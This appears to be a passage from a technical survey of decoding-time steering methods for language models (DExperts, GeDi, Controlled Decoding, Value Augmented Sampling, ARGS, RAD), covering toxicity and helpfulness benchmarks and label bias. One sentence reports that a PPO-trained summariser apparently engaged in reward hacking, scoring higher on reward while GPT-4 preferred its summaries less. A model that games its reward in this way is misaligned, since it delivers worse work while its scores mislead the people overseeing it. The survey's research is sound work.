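The standard test for toxicity is RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 100,000 openings from English web text. The model writes continuations of about 20 tokens, usually 25 per prompt. Perspective API, a classifier trained on online comments, estimates the probability that each continuation is toxic. Researchers usually report each prompt's highest score, averaged over all prompts, and the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or more.

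Liu and colleagues used 10,000 non-toxic prompts and GPT-2 Large, a base model with 774 million parameters. They trained the anti-expert on 160,000 toxic online comments and the expert on 1.4 million non-toxic ones. Diversity in the table is the number of distinct three-word sequences divided by the length of the text.

| Method | Average highest toxicity | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity | Diversity |
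|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.527 | 52.0% | 25.5 | 0.85 |
| PPLM (1,000 prompts) | 0.520 | 51.8% | 32.6 | 0.86 |
| Further training on non-toxic web text | 0.428 | 36.0% | 31.2 | 0.84 |
| Expert alone | 0.485 | 46.4% | 40.6 | 0.86 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 21.7% | 60.0 | 0.83 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.352 | 19.1% | 52.0 | 0.73 |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 12.8% | 32.4 | 0.84 |

The expert alone was nearly as toxic as GPT-2, so most of the effect comes from the contrast between the expert and the anti-expert. In the "anti-expert only" version, the base model takes the expert's place. The subtraction then also penalises everything else typical of online comments, which may explain why this version's text is less fluent and more repetitive. GeDi's high perplexity may be partly due to its recommended settings, which include a penalty for repeating words.

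The guides can be small and trained on little data. With guides of 124 million parameters, DExperts reduced the share of prompts with a toxic continuation slightly further, to 11.8%, at a perplexity of 38.2, and took twice as long as the base model alone. An anti-expert trained on only about 650 toxic comments, with an expert trained on the same amount of non-toxic text, brought toxicity down to about GeDi's level. DExperts also reduced the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 51.5% to 11.1% on GPT-3 Ada, although OpenAI's interface returned only the 100 most likely tokens at each step.

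Human raters saw a smaller difference. They compared single continuations from DExperts and GPT-2 for 120 prompts and judged DExperts less toxic 10 percentage points more often than the reverse, with equal fluency. The automatic scores count the worst of 25 continuations, whereas most single continuations of a harmless prompt are harmless. Krause and colleagues found a larger effect with 100 prompts chosen because they were likely to provoke toxic text. Raters judged 49% of GPT-2 XL's continuations toxic, compared with 30% for PPLM and 16% for GeDi, again with similar fluency. On the largest GPT-3 model, GeDi reduced the share from 57% to 21%.

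For sentiment, Liu and colleagues trained each guide on fewer than 5,000 film reviews and set α to 3.2. They tested neutral prompts, which GPT-2 continued positively about half the time, and negative prompts, each of which it continued negatively all 25 times.

| Method, steering towards positive text | Positive after neutral prompts | Positive after negative prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
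| GPT-2 Large | 50.0% | 0% | 29.3 |
| GeDi | 86.0% | 26.8% | 58.4 |
| Positive expert alone | 79.8% | 43.8% | 64.3 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 60.7% | 4.4% | 46.0 |
| DExperts | 94.5% | 36.4% | 45.8 |

The positive expert did best on negative prompts, but it tended to steer every text towards films. Using the anti-expert alone to avoid negative text did not produce positive text. The classifier that measured sentiment was trained on the same collection of film reviews as DExperts's expert and anti-expert, which could have favoured DExperts. But when Liu and colleagues retrained GeDi on that collection, its results got one or two percentage points worse, so the overlap probably doesn't explain the gap between the two methods.

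Sitdikov and colleagues reran the toxicity test with a different toxicity classifier. CAIF produced a toxic continuation for 3.3% of prompts, compared with 7.5% for DExperts, 11.2% for GeDi and 43.1% for GPT-2. CAIF's perplexity was 15.0, against 32.4 for DExperts, but much of that difference arose because CAIF sampled each token from only 20 candidates. With the same limit, DExperts had a perplexity of 20.2 and a toxic share of 6.4%, both still higher than CAIF's. On the most toxic prompts, however, DExperts produced less toxic text than CAIF, but at a much higher perplexity.

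### DExperts as a later baseline

All these results come from models that only continue text and have had no safety training. Researchers still compare new methods with DExperts, mostly on GPT-2. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop-Think-AutoRegress*, call DExperts a strong baseline. Their model plans the meaning of a passage before writing it, and a small classifier steers the plan. It balanced control and perplexity better than DExperts across a range of guidance strengths, both for avoiding toxicity and for producing negative text. But their method requires training a new language model built on GPT-2 Large, while DExperts leaves the base model unchanged.

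*Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) reports less favourable results. The experiments used GPT-2 Large with 1,199 especially difficult prompts, three continuations per prompt and a temperature of 0.1. The highest toxicity among each prompt's continuations averaged 0.591 for the base model, 0.527 for DExperts and 0.297 for GeDi. The paper's own method, which slightly alters the prompt's internal representation, reached 0.156, and a reward model that guides decoding reached 0.134 to 0.209, depending on its strength.

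The temperature probably explains much of the reversed order of GeDi and DExperts. At 0.1 the base model puts almost all its probability on one or a few tokens, and DExperts chooses only among tokens to which the base model already assigns high probability. Perplexity was 4.13 for the base model, 4.18 for DExperts and 7.46 for GeDi, which suggests that DExperts changed little of the text. On an easier set of prompts the two methods were close, with GeDi at 0.155, DExperts at 0.165 and the base model at 0.179. Saglam and Kalogerias' method also had an advantage, because it used Perspective API during generation and the same classifier then scored the results. They note that Perspective API changes over time, so toxicity scores from 2021 and 2026 are not directly comparable.

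There is less evidence on newer base models. Saglam and Kalogerias left GeDi and DExperts out of their tests on Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 2 because the existing versions depend on GPT-2. Since the guide and the base model must share a vocabulary, each new model family needs new guides. *UniDetox* (2025) tested DExperts on three models with about 7 billion parameters. DExperts performed poorly on OPT and better on Falcon and LLaMA 2.

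### Bias from toxicity labels

A guide trained on toxicity labels also learns the mistakes in those labels. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) describes two sources of error. Annotators unfamiliar with African-American English often mistake it for toxic language. Many toxic comments also attack minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" appear unusually often in text labeled toxic.

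Contrasting two classes cancels only what they share, so it does not remove this problem. If a harmless identity word is three times as likely in toxic comments as in non-toxic ones, DExperts at α = 2 divides its weight by nine.

To measure the effect, Xu and colleagues steered GPT-2 Medium with several methods, including GeDi and PPLM, and calculated how well the steered models predicted real, non-toxic tweets. PPLM raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on tweets in white-aligned English and 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities. For GeDi, they compared tweets in African-American English with equivalents in white-aligned English. Perplexity was about three times as high on the African-American English versions without steering, and almost 400 times as high with strong steering.

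Such ratios can exaggerate the practical effect, since a few tokens with almost no probability can raise perplexity enormously. At GeDi's default strength of 30, perplexity was nearly infinite, and Xu and colleagues had to use 0.3 for their main comparison. But crowdworkers found a similar pattern when they compared the methods' continuations of 50 prompts in each dialect with those of unsteered GPT-2. All the methods reduced toxicity, but they did worse on topic, fluency and style when the prompt was in African-American English. Raters judged GeDi's continuation to be the more on-topic one half as often for these prompts as for prompts in white-aligned English.

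Further training on non-toxic comments also caused a disproportionate loss, so the problem comes more from the labelled data than from decoding-time steering. Xu and colleagues did not test DExperts, but its guide models were trained on the same collection of comments. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that toxicity classifiers overestimate the toxicity of text by or about minorities. This bias also affects the evaluation, because a method can lower its Perspective score by avoiding such text.

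Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, found the same side effect in a model with 1.4 billion parameters. Lower automatic toxicity scores came with worse coverage of text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects. Human raters agreed that the methods made text less toxic on average. But after strong detoxification, they often disagreed with the high scores that remained, which makes further reductions in the score less meaningful.

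In these tests, a simple filter drew up to four continuations, stopped at the first that a separate classifier rated as clearly non-toxic, and otherwise kept the least toxic one. It cut the share of non-toxic prompts with at least one toxic continuation from 44% to 5%, compared with 25% for PPLM. But filtering doesn't avoid the bias, because it also relies on a toxicity classifier.

Xu and colleagues recommend better annotation, and training methods that tolerate biased labels, but they note that the best such training methods are still far from perfect. Careful annotation is expensive, so the small-data result for DExperts is relevant. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers could build anti-experts for different notions of harmful language. People who know a dialect could label a few hundred comments to train an anti-expert, though it would steer less effectively than one trained on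 more data.

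## Controlled Decoding and Value Augmented Sampling: predicting the final reward

GeDi and DExperts contrast two kinds of text, such as toxic and non-toxic comments. Helpfulness is a matter of degree, so Mudgal and colleagues instead trained a guide to predict a numerical reward. Their method, Controlled Decoding, works with any reward that a program or a reward model can compute for a finished answer. Unfinished answers have no reward, so the guide predicts the one that the finished answer will get.

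### The value function and the rule for each token

The guide estimates the base model's *value function*, which is the average reward of the answers the base model would write from a given prefix. If the reward is 1 for texts with an attribute and 0 otherwise, the value is the probability that the finished text will have the attribute, which FUDGE's classifier also estimates.

Suppose a base model can answer a request for help in only four ways. Each answer has an opening and an ending, each counted as one token.

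| Opening | Probability | Ending | Probability after the opening | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.5 | here's how | 0.75 | 8 |
| Sure | 0.5 | whatever | 0.25 | 0 |
| No | 0.5 | but try this | 0.4 | 5 |
| No | 0.5 | go away | 0.6 | 0 |

The value of "Sure" is 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 0 = 6, and the value of "No" is 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 0 = 2. Before the first token, the value is their average, 4.

To choose the next token's probabilities, Mudgal and colleagues maximise

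λ × (expected value after the next token − value now) − KL divergence from the base model's next-token probabilities

The difference in brackets is the *advantage*. It is zero for the base model, whose next values average out to the present one. A larger λ gives more weight to reward and less to staying close to the base model. By the same argument that Korbak and colleagues made for whole answers, the best choice is an exponential reweighting:

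new P(x | prefix) ∝ base(x | prefix) × exp(λ × V(prefix + x))

In the example, "Sure" has a value 4 points higher than "No". At λ = 0.5, the rule multiplies the odds of "Sure" by e², or 7.4, which raises its probability from 0.5 to 0.88.

For a yes-or-no attribute, this rule multiplies by the exponential of the attribute's probability, whereas FUDGE multiplies by the probability itself. At λ = 1, a token that makes failure certain therefore still gets 37% of the weight of one that makes success certain. The rule is optimal only for one token at a time, and Zhou and colleagues criticise it for generally missing the optimum for whole answers.

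### Two ways to train the guide

Mudgal and colleagues compare two training methods. The simpler one, CD-FUDGE, adapts FUDGE to numerical rewards. The base model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the guide learns to predict that score from every prefix of the answer. The loss is half the squared difference between prediction and reward, summed over the prefixes. Predicting the average reward minimizes the squared error, so with enough samples the prediction for each prefix approaches its value.

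The other method, CD-Q, relies on the Bellman identity, by which the value of an unfinished prefix is the average of the values one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities. The value of a finished answer is its reward. CD-Q computes this average from the guide's current predictions and trains the guide to output it for the shorter prefix, treating the average as a fixed number during each update. Deep Q-learning, which researchers had used to train programs to play Atari games, inspired the method.

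The table gives the targets for the example. The CD-Q column assumes that the guide already predicts the correct values one token later.

| Prefix | CD-FUDGE targets | Their average | CD-Q target |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 8 in 37.5% of samples, 5 in 20%, 0 in 42.5% | 4 | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 2 = 4 |
| Sure | 8 in 75% of samples, 0 in 25% | 6 | 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 0 = 6 |
| No | 5 in 40% of samples, 0 in 60% | 2 | 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 0 = 2 |

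CD-FUDGE's targets are right on average but vary a lot. The rewards after "Sure" have a standard deviation of 3.5, so an average over four samples would typically be off by about 1.7. In a long answer, one bad sentence near the end lowers the target for every earlier prefix, however good the opening was. CD-Q's targets don't depend on which ending was sampled from the base model.

CD-Q's drawback is that its targets can be wrong. If the guide predicts 4 instead of 8 for "Sure, here's how", the target for "Sure" falls from 6 to 3, and the error carries over to the empty prefix. Such errors are large early in training, when the guide has learned little. Mudgal and colleagues prove that, on average, CD-FUDGE's training steps point in the same direction as steps computed from the true values. They give no such proof for their simple version of CD-Q, though they note that a modified version is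 known to converge.

Research outside language models doesn't clearly favour either kind of target. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) compares them for predicting whether a robot will succeed at a task. It adopts targets based on the next prediction because they vary less, but predictors trained on either kind told successes from failures about equally well. *TD or not TD* (2018), which studied agents acting on visual input, found that training on final outcomes worked well even when rewards were rare and delayed. Training on final outcomes was also more stable than training on the next prediction when rewards were noisy, as a reward model's scores often are.

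CD-Q can also learn from text that the base model did not write. Suppose that people wrote the training answers, and that half of those beginning with "Sure" continue with "whatever". CD-FUDGE would then learn a value of 4 for "Sure", which is the average reward of the people's answers. CD-Q weights the two endings by the base model's probabilities, 0.75 and 0.25, and still gets 6. The training text only determines which prefixes the guide is trained on. CD-Q therefore avoids the mismatch that affected FUDGE's formality classifier, and a developer can score an existing collection of answers once and train on it. But the base model has to compute its next-token probabilities for every training prefix. The guide also needs reasonable predictions for next tokens that never appear in the training text, since they are part of the average.

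### Choosing among blocks of tokens

A program can use the same guide without adjusting any probabilities. In blockwise selection, the base model writes K continuations, or blocks, of M tokens each. The guide predicts the final reward for each block, and the program keeps the one with the highest prediction. It repeats this until it keeps a block that ends the answer. If a block is as long as the whole answer, the method becomes best-of-K.

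Blockwise selection has no guidance strength, so the number of candidates, K, controls how strongly the output is steered. Mudgal and colleagues apply the KL bound for best-of-K, log K − (K − 1)/K, to each block. With K = 6 this is 0.96 per block, or 2.9 for an answer of three blocks. Best-of-50 has almost the same bound but generates 50 tokens for each one it keeps, while blockwise selection generates 6. Blockwise selection can also display the first part of an answer after M tokens, while best-of-K has to finish all the candidates first.

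Choosing the best version of each part saves the most computation when an answer's quality depends on many separate parts. Suppose an answer has ten parts and the base model writes each part well half the time. Only one whole answer in 1,024 has ten good parts. If the program writes six versions of each part and can recognise a good one, it gets all ten right 85% of the time. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses rewards that are sums over independent parts. To reach a given average reward per part, the number of whole sequences needed grows exponentially with their length, while the number of candidates needed for each part doesn't depend on length. In real answers, a paragraph can be good by itself and still make the rest of the answer worse, so the guide has to predict what will follow.

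### Experiments with PaLM 2

Mudgal and colleagues used PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model, both as the base model and as the starting point for the guides. They compared Controlled Decoding with best-of-K and three fine-tuning methods. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for raising a model's reward. DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and IPO is a variant of DPO. For both, the model being trained generated the two answers in each pair, and the one with the higher reward was treated as better.

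The first goal was to write longer replies in Reddit conversations. The reward was the logarithm of the reply's length divided by 1,024 tokens. A program can measure length exactly, so this test avoids the errors of a reward model. With K = 6, blockwise CD-Q roughly matched best-of-50. Per-token steering, with either guide, also gave longer replies than DPO and IPO at the same KL divergence.

Blockwise CD-FUDGE did much worse than blockwise CD-Q. Mudgal and colleagues suspect that this was because CD-FUDGE's predictions were much noisier, as they found when they had both guides predict the length of finished replies. Blockwise decoding chooses the candidate with the highest prediction, and when predictions are noisy, the highest one tends to be too high. This may be why noise did less harm in per-token steering.

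For helpfulness and harmlessness, Mudgal and colleagues trained a reward model on human preferences between pairs of chatbot answers. They then used a larger model, PaLM 2-L, to judge whether the steered replies were better than the base model's. Per-token steering improved the replies little, while blockwise selection improved them substantially with either guide, though no variant matched best-of-K. The results for summaries of Reddit posts were similar, with blockwise CD-Q better than IPO but worse than best-of-K.

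The guides' accuracy helps explain this. On 1,500 pairs of finished answers, where there was nothing left to forecast, CD-FUDGE and CD-Q each picked the one that people preferred 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model. Guessing would give 50%, so the guides lost more than a third of the reward model's advantage over chance. Best-of-K avoids this loss by using the reward model directly. Mudgal and colleagues think noisy training data are the likely cause of the loss and suggest learning methods better suited to noisy rewards.

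CD-Q lost its advantage over CD-FUDGE in this accuracy test, although its targets were meant to reduce noise. This may be because CD-Q removes the variation between endings but not the errors in the reward model's scores.

Larger blocks gave better results at the same KL divergence. The largest blocks tested had 32 tokens, because the savings over best-of-K would disappear with longer ones. Blockwise selection also worked on a model already fine-tuned with DPO, where K = 8 gave about the same quality and KL divergence as K = 32 did with the original model. But with K = 4, DPO with blockwise CD-Q was no better than DPO with best-of-4.

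Later studies have found larger gains from blockwise selection. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) used prompts from the same collection of chatbot conversations and measured the lowest of several rewards. Choosing among four candidate blocks of 16 tokens at a time gave a higher score than best-of-16. This is consistent with the PaLM 2 results, which compare methods at equal KL divergence. An answer of 256 tokens has 16 such blocks, and by the formula above, choosing among four candidates for each block allows a KL divergence of up to 10.2, compared with 1.8 for best-of-16. Blockwise selection can therefore give more reward for the same computation while moving much further from the base model.

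Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025) improved the method in *Adaptive Blockwise Search* by generating more candidates for the early blocks. Instead of three candidates for each of four blocks, for example, the program might generate six for the first block, then three, two and one. Across eight models and four tasks, this did better than best-of-30 with the same computation in 31 of 32 comparisons. On grade-school mathematics problems, Mistral-7B's answers with this method beat its unsteered answers 77% of the time, compared with 54% for best-of-30. One reason is that the scores of competing blocks varied most at the beginning, with their variance falling by 46% from the first block to the second and by over 75% by the fourth. Quamar and colleagues scored the blocks with ready-made reward models instead of training a value function.

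*KARL* (2026) applies the idea to agents that search for information. A language model with 4 billion parameters predicts whether the agent will succeed, and at each step the program takes the candidate with the highest predicted chance of success. The model learns from the agent's own attempts, with the final success or failure as the target at every token, the same kind of target that CD-FUDGE uses.

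### Using a guide with another base model

Mudgal and colleagues also tested whether a guide still works with a different base model. They used the guide for length with PaLM 2-S and the one for helpfulness and harmlessness with PaLM 2-XS, without retraining either. Blockwise CD-Q performed about as well as best-of-K on the new models. The DPO experiment described above was a similar test, since the guide had not been trained on text from the fine-tuned model.

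A value function describes how one particular model would finish an answer, but it could still guide the new models because blockwise selection only requires it to rank a few continuations correctly. Overestimating every reward by two points, for example, wouldn't change the choice. The new models also belonged to the same family as the original and probably continue many prefixes in similar ways. The experiments don't show how well a value function would transfer to an unrelated model, or to one that often fails where the original succeeds.

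### Value Augmented Sampling and TD(λ)

Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) arrived at the same rule independently in *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization*. They wanted to avoid a difficulty with PPO, which trains a language model and a value function together. Each time the language model changes, the value function must be updated to match, and errors in the value function lead to bad updates of the language model. Value Augmented Sampling leaves the language model unchanged, so the guide learns the values of a fixed model.

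The guide reads a prefix and outputs one number, so the program has to run it once for every candidate token. To save time, the program scores only the k most likely tokens under the base model, usually 20, and reweights them by exp(β × value), where β is the guidance strength, which Mudgal and colleagues call λ. FUDGE discards the other tokens, but Value Augmented Sampling keeps them and gives each the average value of the k scored tokens. Without this step, the program would in effect assign them a value of 0, which could be far too high or too low. Omitting this step made the results considerably worse.

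The training target is a mixture of the two kinds used in Controlled Decoding. Han and colleagues first let the base model write answers and have the reward model score them. They then train the guide with TD(λ), where TD stands for temporal difference and λ is a mixing weight between 0 and 1 (not a guidance strength). The program computes the targets from the end of an answer back to the beginning. The prefix just before the last token gets the final reward as its target. For every earlier prefix,

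target(prefix) = (1 − λ) × V(prefix + next token) + λ × target(prefix + next token)

V is the guide's current prediction, and the next token is the one that follows in the sampled answer. At λ = 1, the target for every prefix is the final reward, as in CD-FUDGE. At λ = 0, the target is the guide's prediction one token later. Values of λ in between combine predictions from many later points with the final reward.

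In the earlier example, suppose the sampled answer is "Sure, whatever", with a reward of 0, and the guide correctly gives "Sure" a value of 6. The target for the empty prefix is 0 at λ = 1, 6 at λ = 0 and 3 at λ = 0.5. The true value is 4, and the targets average 4 over many samples for any λ, as long as the guide's predictions for "Sure" and "No" are correct. A lower λ reduces the noise from the rest of the answer but makes the target depend more on the guide's predictions.

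Han and colleagues used λ = 0.95 in most experiments. The final reward then makes up 38% of the target at 20 tokens before the end, but only 8% at 50 tokens before the end. Setting λ to 0 made the results slightly worse.

CD-Q averages over all the tokens the base model might write next, while TD(λ) uses only the next token in the training text. For TD(λ), the base model therefore has to write that text, or the guide will learn to predict the final rewards of another writer's continuations. Han and colleagues call their data online because the base model generates them, but the training is offline because the guide doesn't affect the texts it learns from.

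Averaging over every possible token may also be harmful in practice. Han and colleagues tested guides that output a value for every token in the vocabulary at once, which would make steering much faster. They trained one version on the exact average over all next tokens, as CD-Q does, and another on the single token that appears in the text. The version trained on the single token did much better. They attribute this to unlikely tokens, which a guide rarely sees in training and may give arbitrary values that distort the average. Even the best of these faster guides did worse than the guide that reads each extended prefix.

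### Comparisons with fine-tuning and best-of-128

Han and colleagues tested whether the source supports everything in a summary, whether the summary includes the main ideas, and whether it is concise. The base model was a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, which they had fine-tuned on the summaries in the dataset. GPT-4 compared pairs of summaries, and the table shows how often it preferred summaries from Value Augmented Sampling.

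| Compared with | Supported by source | Main ideas | Concise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 73% | 77% | 75% | 75% |
| PPO | 65% | 59% | 56% | 60% |
| PPO with tree search | 62% | 55% | 54% | 57% |
| FUDGE | 59% | 61% | 59% | 60% |
| Best-of-128 | 50% | 48% | 49% | 49% |

Value Augmented Sampling was nearly as good as best-of-128 and about 4.4 times faster with k = 20. The speed comparison leaves out the time best-of-128 needs to score its 128 answers with the reward model. In the test of conciseness, PPO earned a higher reward than Value Augmented Sampling, but GPT-4 preferred PPO's summaries less often, which suggests reward hacking. The comparison with FUDGE doesn't isolate the effect of the training target, because the FUDGE guide learned from human labels and the other guide learned from a reward model's scores.

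In chatbot conversations, with GPT-4 as the judge, Value Augmented Sampling beat DPO 55% of the time and was about as good as best-of-128. On the same task, Han and colleagues tested a guide trained with λ = 1, which is essentially CD-FUDGE. It earned less reward than their usual guide at the same KL divergence, which is more direct evidence for mixing in the guide's own predictions.

The comparison with PPO in this test is less informative. Han and colleagues tried three implementations and over 20 combinations of settings, but PPO remained unstable. They note that others had the same trouble with this dataset, but a poorly trained PPO model doesn't show how well PPO can perform. DPO learned directly from the preference data and did not use the reward model, so its lower reward is partly due to its different objective.

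The steered model lost less of its other knowledge than the fine-tuned one. On multiple-choice medical questions, the base model answered 33.8% correctly, compared with 31.1% with Value Augmented Sampling and 25.9% after DPO, although the two methods did equally well in the chatbot test. On MT-Bench, a test of conversations on many subjects, the base model scored 3.38, DPO 3.91 and Value Augmented Sampling 4.29. The guide therefore generalized to questions outside its training data.

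Better value predictions led to better answers. To estimate the true value of a half-written answer, Han and colleagues had the base model finish it ten times and averaged the rewards. Training the guide on 96,000 examples instead of 32,000 reduced its mean squared error on these values from 0.85 to 0.68 and raised the reward of the steered answers from 0.29 to 0.41. Larger guides also worked better, but even with a 1-billion-parameter guide, the 7-billion-parameter chatbot's steered answers were better than its unsteered ones 68% of the time.

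### Steering a model through an API

Value Augmented Sampling needs the base model's token probabilities but not its weights or internal activations, so Han and colleagues could apply it to GPT-3.5, which OpenAI offered only through an API, an interface for other programs to send requests to the model. The task was to turn a request for a home into a correct series of commands for a property search service. GPT-3.5 answered 8,000 such requests, and each answer received a reward for success or failure. Han and colleagues then trained a guide with 1 billion parameters on the results.

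At each step, the API returned the five most likely next tokens with their probabilities. The program added the guide's scores and took the token with the highest total. With only a description of the commands in the prompt, the success rate rose from 17.4% to 27.9%. When the prompt also included one worked example, it rose from 62.8% to 84.5%. Steering helped more with the example, probably because the correct next token was then more often among the five.

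The program has to choose each token before requesting the next, so it needs a separate request for every token. Blockwise selection needs only the text of several short continuations, if the API lets a program continue from a partial answer.

### When the guide is wrong

*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) points out that the exponential in the per-token rule can magnify prediction errors. At a guidance strength of 10, a prediction that is 0.1 too high multiplies a token's weight by 2.7. Its method instead removes every token whose predicted value is below a threshold and leaves the others in the base model's proportions, so an error matters only if it moves a token across the threshold.

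When the filter and Controlled Decoding used the same guide, the filter's answers stayed closer to the base model's at a given level of safety. Einbinder and colleagues also added random noise to the guide's predictions. The filter gave a higher share of harmless answers than Controlled Decoding in 14 of 15 comparisons. On one dataset, 76% of the base model's answers were harmless, compared with 79.5% for Controlled Decoding and 93.5% for the filter without added noise.

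But the noise itself did little harm to Controlled Decoding. On that dataset, its share of harmless answers stayed between 79.5% and 83% at every noise level, while the filter's share fell as low as 85%. The guidance strength was only 0.2 and the values lie between 0 and 1, so accurate predictions could change the relative weights of two tokens by a factor of at most 1.22. The test therefore shows that such weak steering achieves little, but it leaves open how well Controlled Decoding copes with noise when it steers strongly.

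The training data can also give the guide too little information to distinguish one token from another. In *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a guide to predict the final reward from every prefix, as CD-FUDGE does, but on answers from existing datasets. After the first few positions, its predictions were nearly the same for every token. They then changed the loss so that only the average prediction over an answer had to match the reward. A separate reward model scored Qwen3-1.7B's answers to general instructions at an average of 1.81 without steering, 3.13 with per-token steering using the usual loss, and 5.53 with per-token steering using the new loss. For responses to harmful requests, the scores were −6.47, 12.99 and 16.25.

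The new loss steered better, but it no longer forces the guide to learn the value function. If an answer has a reward of 6, predictions of 6, 6 and 6 at three positions give zero loss, and so do predictions of 2, 6 and 10. Hu and colleagues report that the guide gives lower scores to passages they deliberately made worse, so the differences between tokens carry some information, but the scores may not accurately predict the final reward.

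Hu and colleagues also reduced the influence of faulty predictions by steering only where the base model is uncertain about the next token, as measured by the entropy of the next-token probabilities. For nearly all the models they tested, the best results came from steering between 20% and 80% of the tokens. When they steered every token, raising the guidance strength sometimes made the answers worse, but with selective steering they could use higher strengths and get better results. Sitdikov and colleagues had skipped predictable tokens to save computation, and in Hu and colleagues' tests skipping them often improved the answers too.

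## ARGS: scoring unfinished answers with a reward model made for finished ones

Controlled Decoding and Value Augmented Sampling must both first train a guide on scored answers to steer generation. *ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) skips this step and scores unfinished answers with an ordinary reward model, which learns only from finished ones.

### How a reward model learns from pairs

Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which a person has marked the better one. The standard training objective is the *Bradley-Terry loss*, which comes from a 1952 model of paired comparisons. If r is the reward model's score, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

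P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that this formula gives to the person's choice. If the better answer scores 3 and the worse one 1, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the scores are swapped, the loss is 2.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change it.

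Most reward models are transformers that read from left to right and output a number at every token. As Nikulkov (2026) points out in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, the standard method uses only the number at the answer's last token.

### Adding the score to the base model's log-probability

ARGS stands for Alignment as Reward-Guided Search. At each step, the program takes the base model's k most likely next tokens and appends each one to the prefix. The reward model scores every extended prefix as if it were a finished answer, and the program computes

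score(x) = log base(x | prefix) + w × r(prefix + x)

where w is the guidance strength. The greedy version picks the token with the highest total, and the stochastic version samples from the softmax of the totals. The rule has the same form as Controlled Decoding's, but the score of the fragment replaces a prediction of the final reward. Developers can therefore switch to a new reward model without training anything else.

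For their main test, Khanov and colleagues fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters on the preferred answers in HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. Their reward model picked the preferred answer in 74.6% of held-out pairs. With k = 10 and w = 1.5, greedy ARGS raised the average reward to 6.87, from 5.73 with ordinary greedy decoding. GPT-4 rated the ARGS answers as better than or equal to those from greedy decoding 64% of the time. Against ordinary top-k sampling, the figure was only 54%. Because this includes ties, two equally good methods could also reach it.

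In another test, with a base model of 1.3 billion parameters, the average reward was 5.98 for ARGS, 5.88 for PPO and 5.65 for DPO. In both tests, the reward model that guided ARGS also scored the results, which favours ARGS.

Raising w steers generation harder towards high-scoring prefixes, but it increased the average reward of the answers only up to a point and then lowered it. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a large w favours short-term reward. One of their sample answers, generated at the usual w, recommends leather gloves and then has seven sentences in a row that begin "They are also". Each one may have made the text so far look like a slightly better recommendation to the reward model.

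ARGS remains a common baseline. For example, *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) runs it with k = 25 and a strength of 0.5 or 1.

### Reward-Augmented Decoding: a squared loss on every prefix

Deng and Raffel (2023) did train their reward model on prefixes in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*. Their method, RAD, learns from single texts, each labeled between 0 and 1, such as 2 million online comments that people had rated for toxicity. As in FUDGE, every prefix inherits the label of the whole text. The loss is a weighted average of the squared differences between prediction and label, with the prediction after t tokens given weight t. In a comment of 20 tokens, the second half therefore carries 74% of the weight. Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens (2024) explain in *ARM* that this gives more weight to prefixes close to the full text, which is what the label describes.

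The reward model is one-directional, meaning that its internal vectors for a token depend only on that token and earlier ones, so the program can store the prefix's vectors and process only the new token for each candidate. A model that reads in both directions would have to reprocess the whole prefix. RAD still runs the reward model once per candidate, which later reward-model designs avoid. RAD then adds β times the predicted label to the logit of each of the k most likely tokens and samples from those tokens.

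On the toxicity test that Liu and colleagues used for DExperts, RAD steered GPT-2 Large with a guide of 124 million parameters. Deng and Raffel rescored the older methods' texts with the 2023 version of Perspective API. The average highest toxicity was 0.384 for GPT-2, 0.242 for GeDi, 0.201 for DExperts and 0.183 for RAD with β = 50 and k = 20. At β = 300, RAD's score fell to 0.099. RAD's perplexity at β = 50 was 13.1, compared with 32.4 for DExperts, partly because RAD sampled from only 20 tokens. With k = 50, RAD had the same toxicity and a perplexity of 17.6.

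RAD also produced positive continuations for up to 64% of negative prompts, compared with 36% for DExperts. However, RAD's guide was trained on millions of reviews, while DExperts' guides were trained on fewer than 5,000.

With LLaMA 65B as the base model, the same small guide added only about 3% to the computation but steered less effectively. At β = 100 and k = 20, the average highest toxicity was 0.232, compared with 0.148 for GPT-2 Large. Deng and Raffel attribute this to LLaMA dividing text into tokens differently, which may distort the guide's scores.

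### Why training on finished answers leaves prefix scores open

ARGS only works if a reward model's score for an unfinished answer is informative about the finished one. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, argue that training does not guarantee this. According to their Theorem 1, a reward model that minimises the Bradley-Terry loss on finished answers may give any score to an unfinished one.

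To see why, write an answer's score as a sum of contributions, one from each token. The score of a prefix is the sum of its tokens' contributions. Training determines only the total for the full answer, so an answer of ten tokens gives one equation with ten unknowns. Any set of contributions with the right total has the same loss.

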